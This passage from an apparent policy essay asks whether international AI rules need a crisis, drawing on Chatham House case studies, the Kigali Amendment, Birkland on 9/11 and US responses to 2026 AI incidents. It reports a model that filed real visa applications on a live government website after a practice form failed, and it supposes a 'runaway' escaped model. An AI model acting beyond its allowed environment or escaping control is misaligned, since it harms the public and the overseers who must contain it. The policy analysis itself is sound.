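| WannaCry, 2017 | Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, but few international rules followed | Britain had a credible technical agency, while no international body had jurisdiction |
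| Covid-19 | A pandemic agreement with important commitments missing or non-binding | Countries disputed the virus's origin, distrusted experts and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization was weak |

Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create any from scratch. Even the Financial Stability Board, created after the financial crisis, succeeded an existing forum. If that is right, waiting for a crisis is a poor strategy even for people who believe only a crisis will bring reform.

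Three contrasting cases can suggest this pattern but can't establish it. Chatham House also studied only crises, so its cases don't show that reform needs one. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 both took effect before the agent incidents of summer 2026. The claim that reform needs a crisis is more plausible for binding rules between the major powers, which neither of these is.

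Chatham House therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements. Governments would settle an agreement's scope, main obligations and wording in calm conditions, and postpone the harder decision to bring it into force. They would write it in modules, so negotiators could use the parts that fitted the crisis, and rely on existing bodies to enforce it.

For the runaway model, countries could draft a short agreement on emergency requests to cloud providers abroad. It would set out who may send a request, what evidence must come with it and how quickly the other government must answer. If drafting and updating it cost $2 million a year, the chance of a crisis were 2% and the agreement saved $1 billion when it fitted the crisis, it would be worthwhile if *f* were above 10%. This threshold is much lower than the one for the response team, mainly because a draft costs so little.

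Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. A US-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were ready to support it. Informal talks alongside the official negotiations let countries explore ideas without committing themselves. Kigali is good evidence that an early draft can save time later. But no sudden disaster forced governments to sign, so it is also evidence that patient diplomacy can succeed without a crisis.

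### What a disaster may teach

A crisis can also produce bad policy. Birkland argues that the emergency response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was generally good and gave little reason to reorganise emergency management. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, and attention shifted from natural disasters to terrorism. Politicians spread money for equipment so widely that some small cities had plenty while New York and Washington wanted more. Birkland believes the changes seriously weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

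Birkland argues persuasively that the government learned the wrong lesson from the September 11 attacks, but the consequences of that lesson are less certain. He acknowledges that FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency.

Drafting rules before a crisis gives critics more time to find self-serving provisions, but some may still survive. Whoever has a text ready when a crisis makes new rules possible has an advantage, and that could be a company that wants rules its competitors can't meet. Countries outside the drafting group may also have to accept terms they didn't help write, as many poorer countries did after the financial crisis. Chatham House wants them involved early for this reason.

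The first large AI disaster might also be so severe that people could not recover and apply its lessons. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency now. The claim in their title is hard to dispute for disasters of that kind.

A smaller disaster might be too ambiguous to produce lasting rules. According to Chatham House, a crisis is most likely to produce them if the problem is undeniable, all major powers suffer equally, people trust the relevant experts, and countries already have ways to coordinate. The runaway model would probably not meet most of these conditions, because governments could dispute its cause and the harm could fall mostly on countries that have no leading AI company. A failure of AI systems that banks everywhere use would be more likely to lead to lasting rules, because it would resemble the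 financial crisis.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change policy?

Federal agencies moved quickly when Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Within days the task force had put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, and NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices the next day.

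Ten technical practices take more than a week to write, and NIST had been working on AI incidents since at least its May workshop. The timing therefore fits Chatham House's view that crises speed up what already exists. The summer's incidents may have made the work more urgent, but the agencies might have published something similar without them.

Congress did much less. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The initial momentum came only partly from the incidents. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive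 for the bill.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem had widespread attention, but the politics did not favor action. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that the Republican speaker of the House wanted AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader wanted Congress to act immediately. Most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election, and Democrats expected to have more power in January. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord in September, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

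The election may have created a better opportunity to act than the incidents did. Democrats won both chambers, and in an exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about escaped models. Incoming committee leaders were already resisting a special AI panel that would take the subject away from them.

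WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* lists data centres, safety standards, monitoring and research among the Democrats' likely priorities. None of these would settle who leads the response to an AI emergency. Lawmakers could start from Lieu's kill switch bill in January, but they would need to extend it to unreleased models before it could help with the runaway model.
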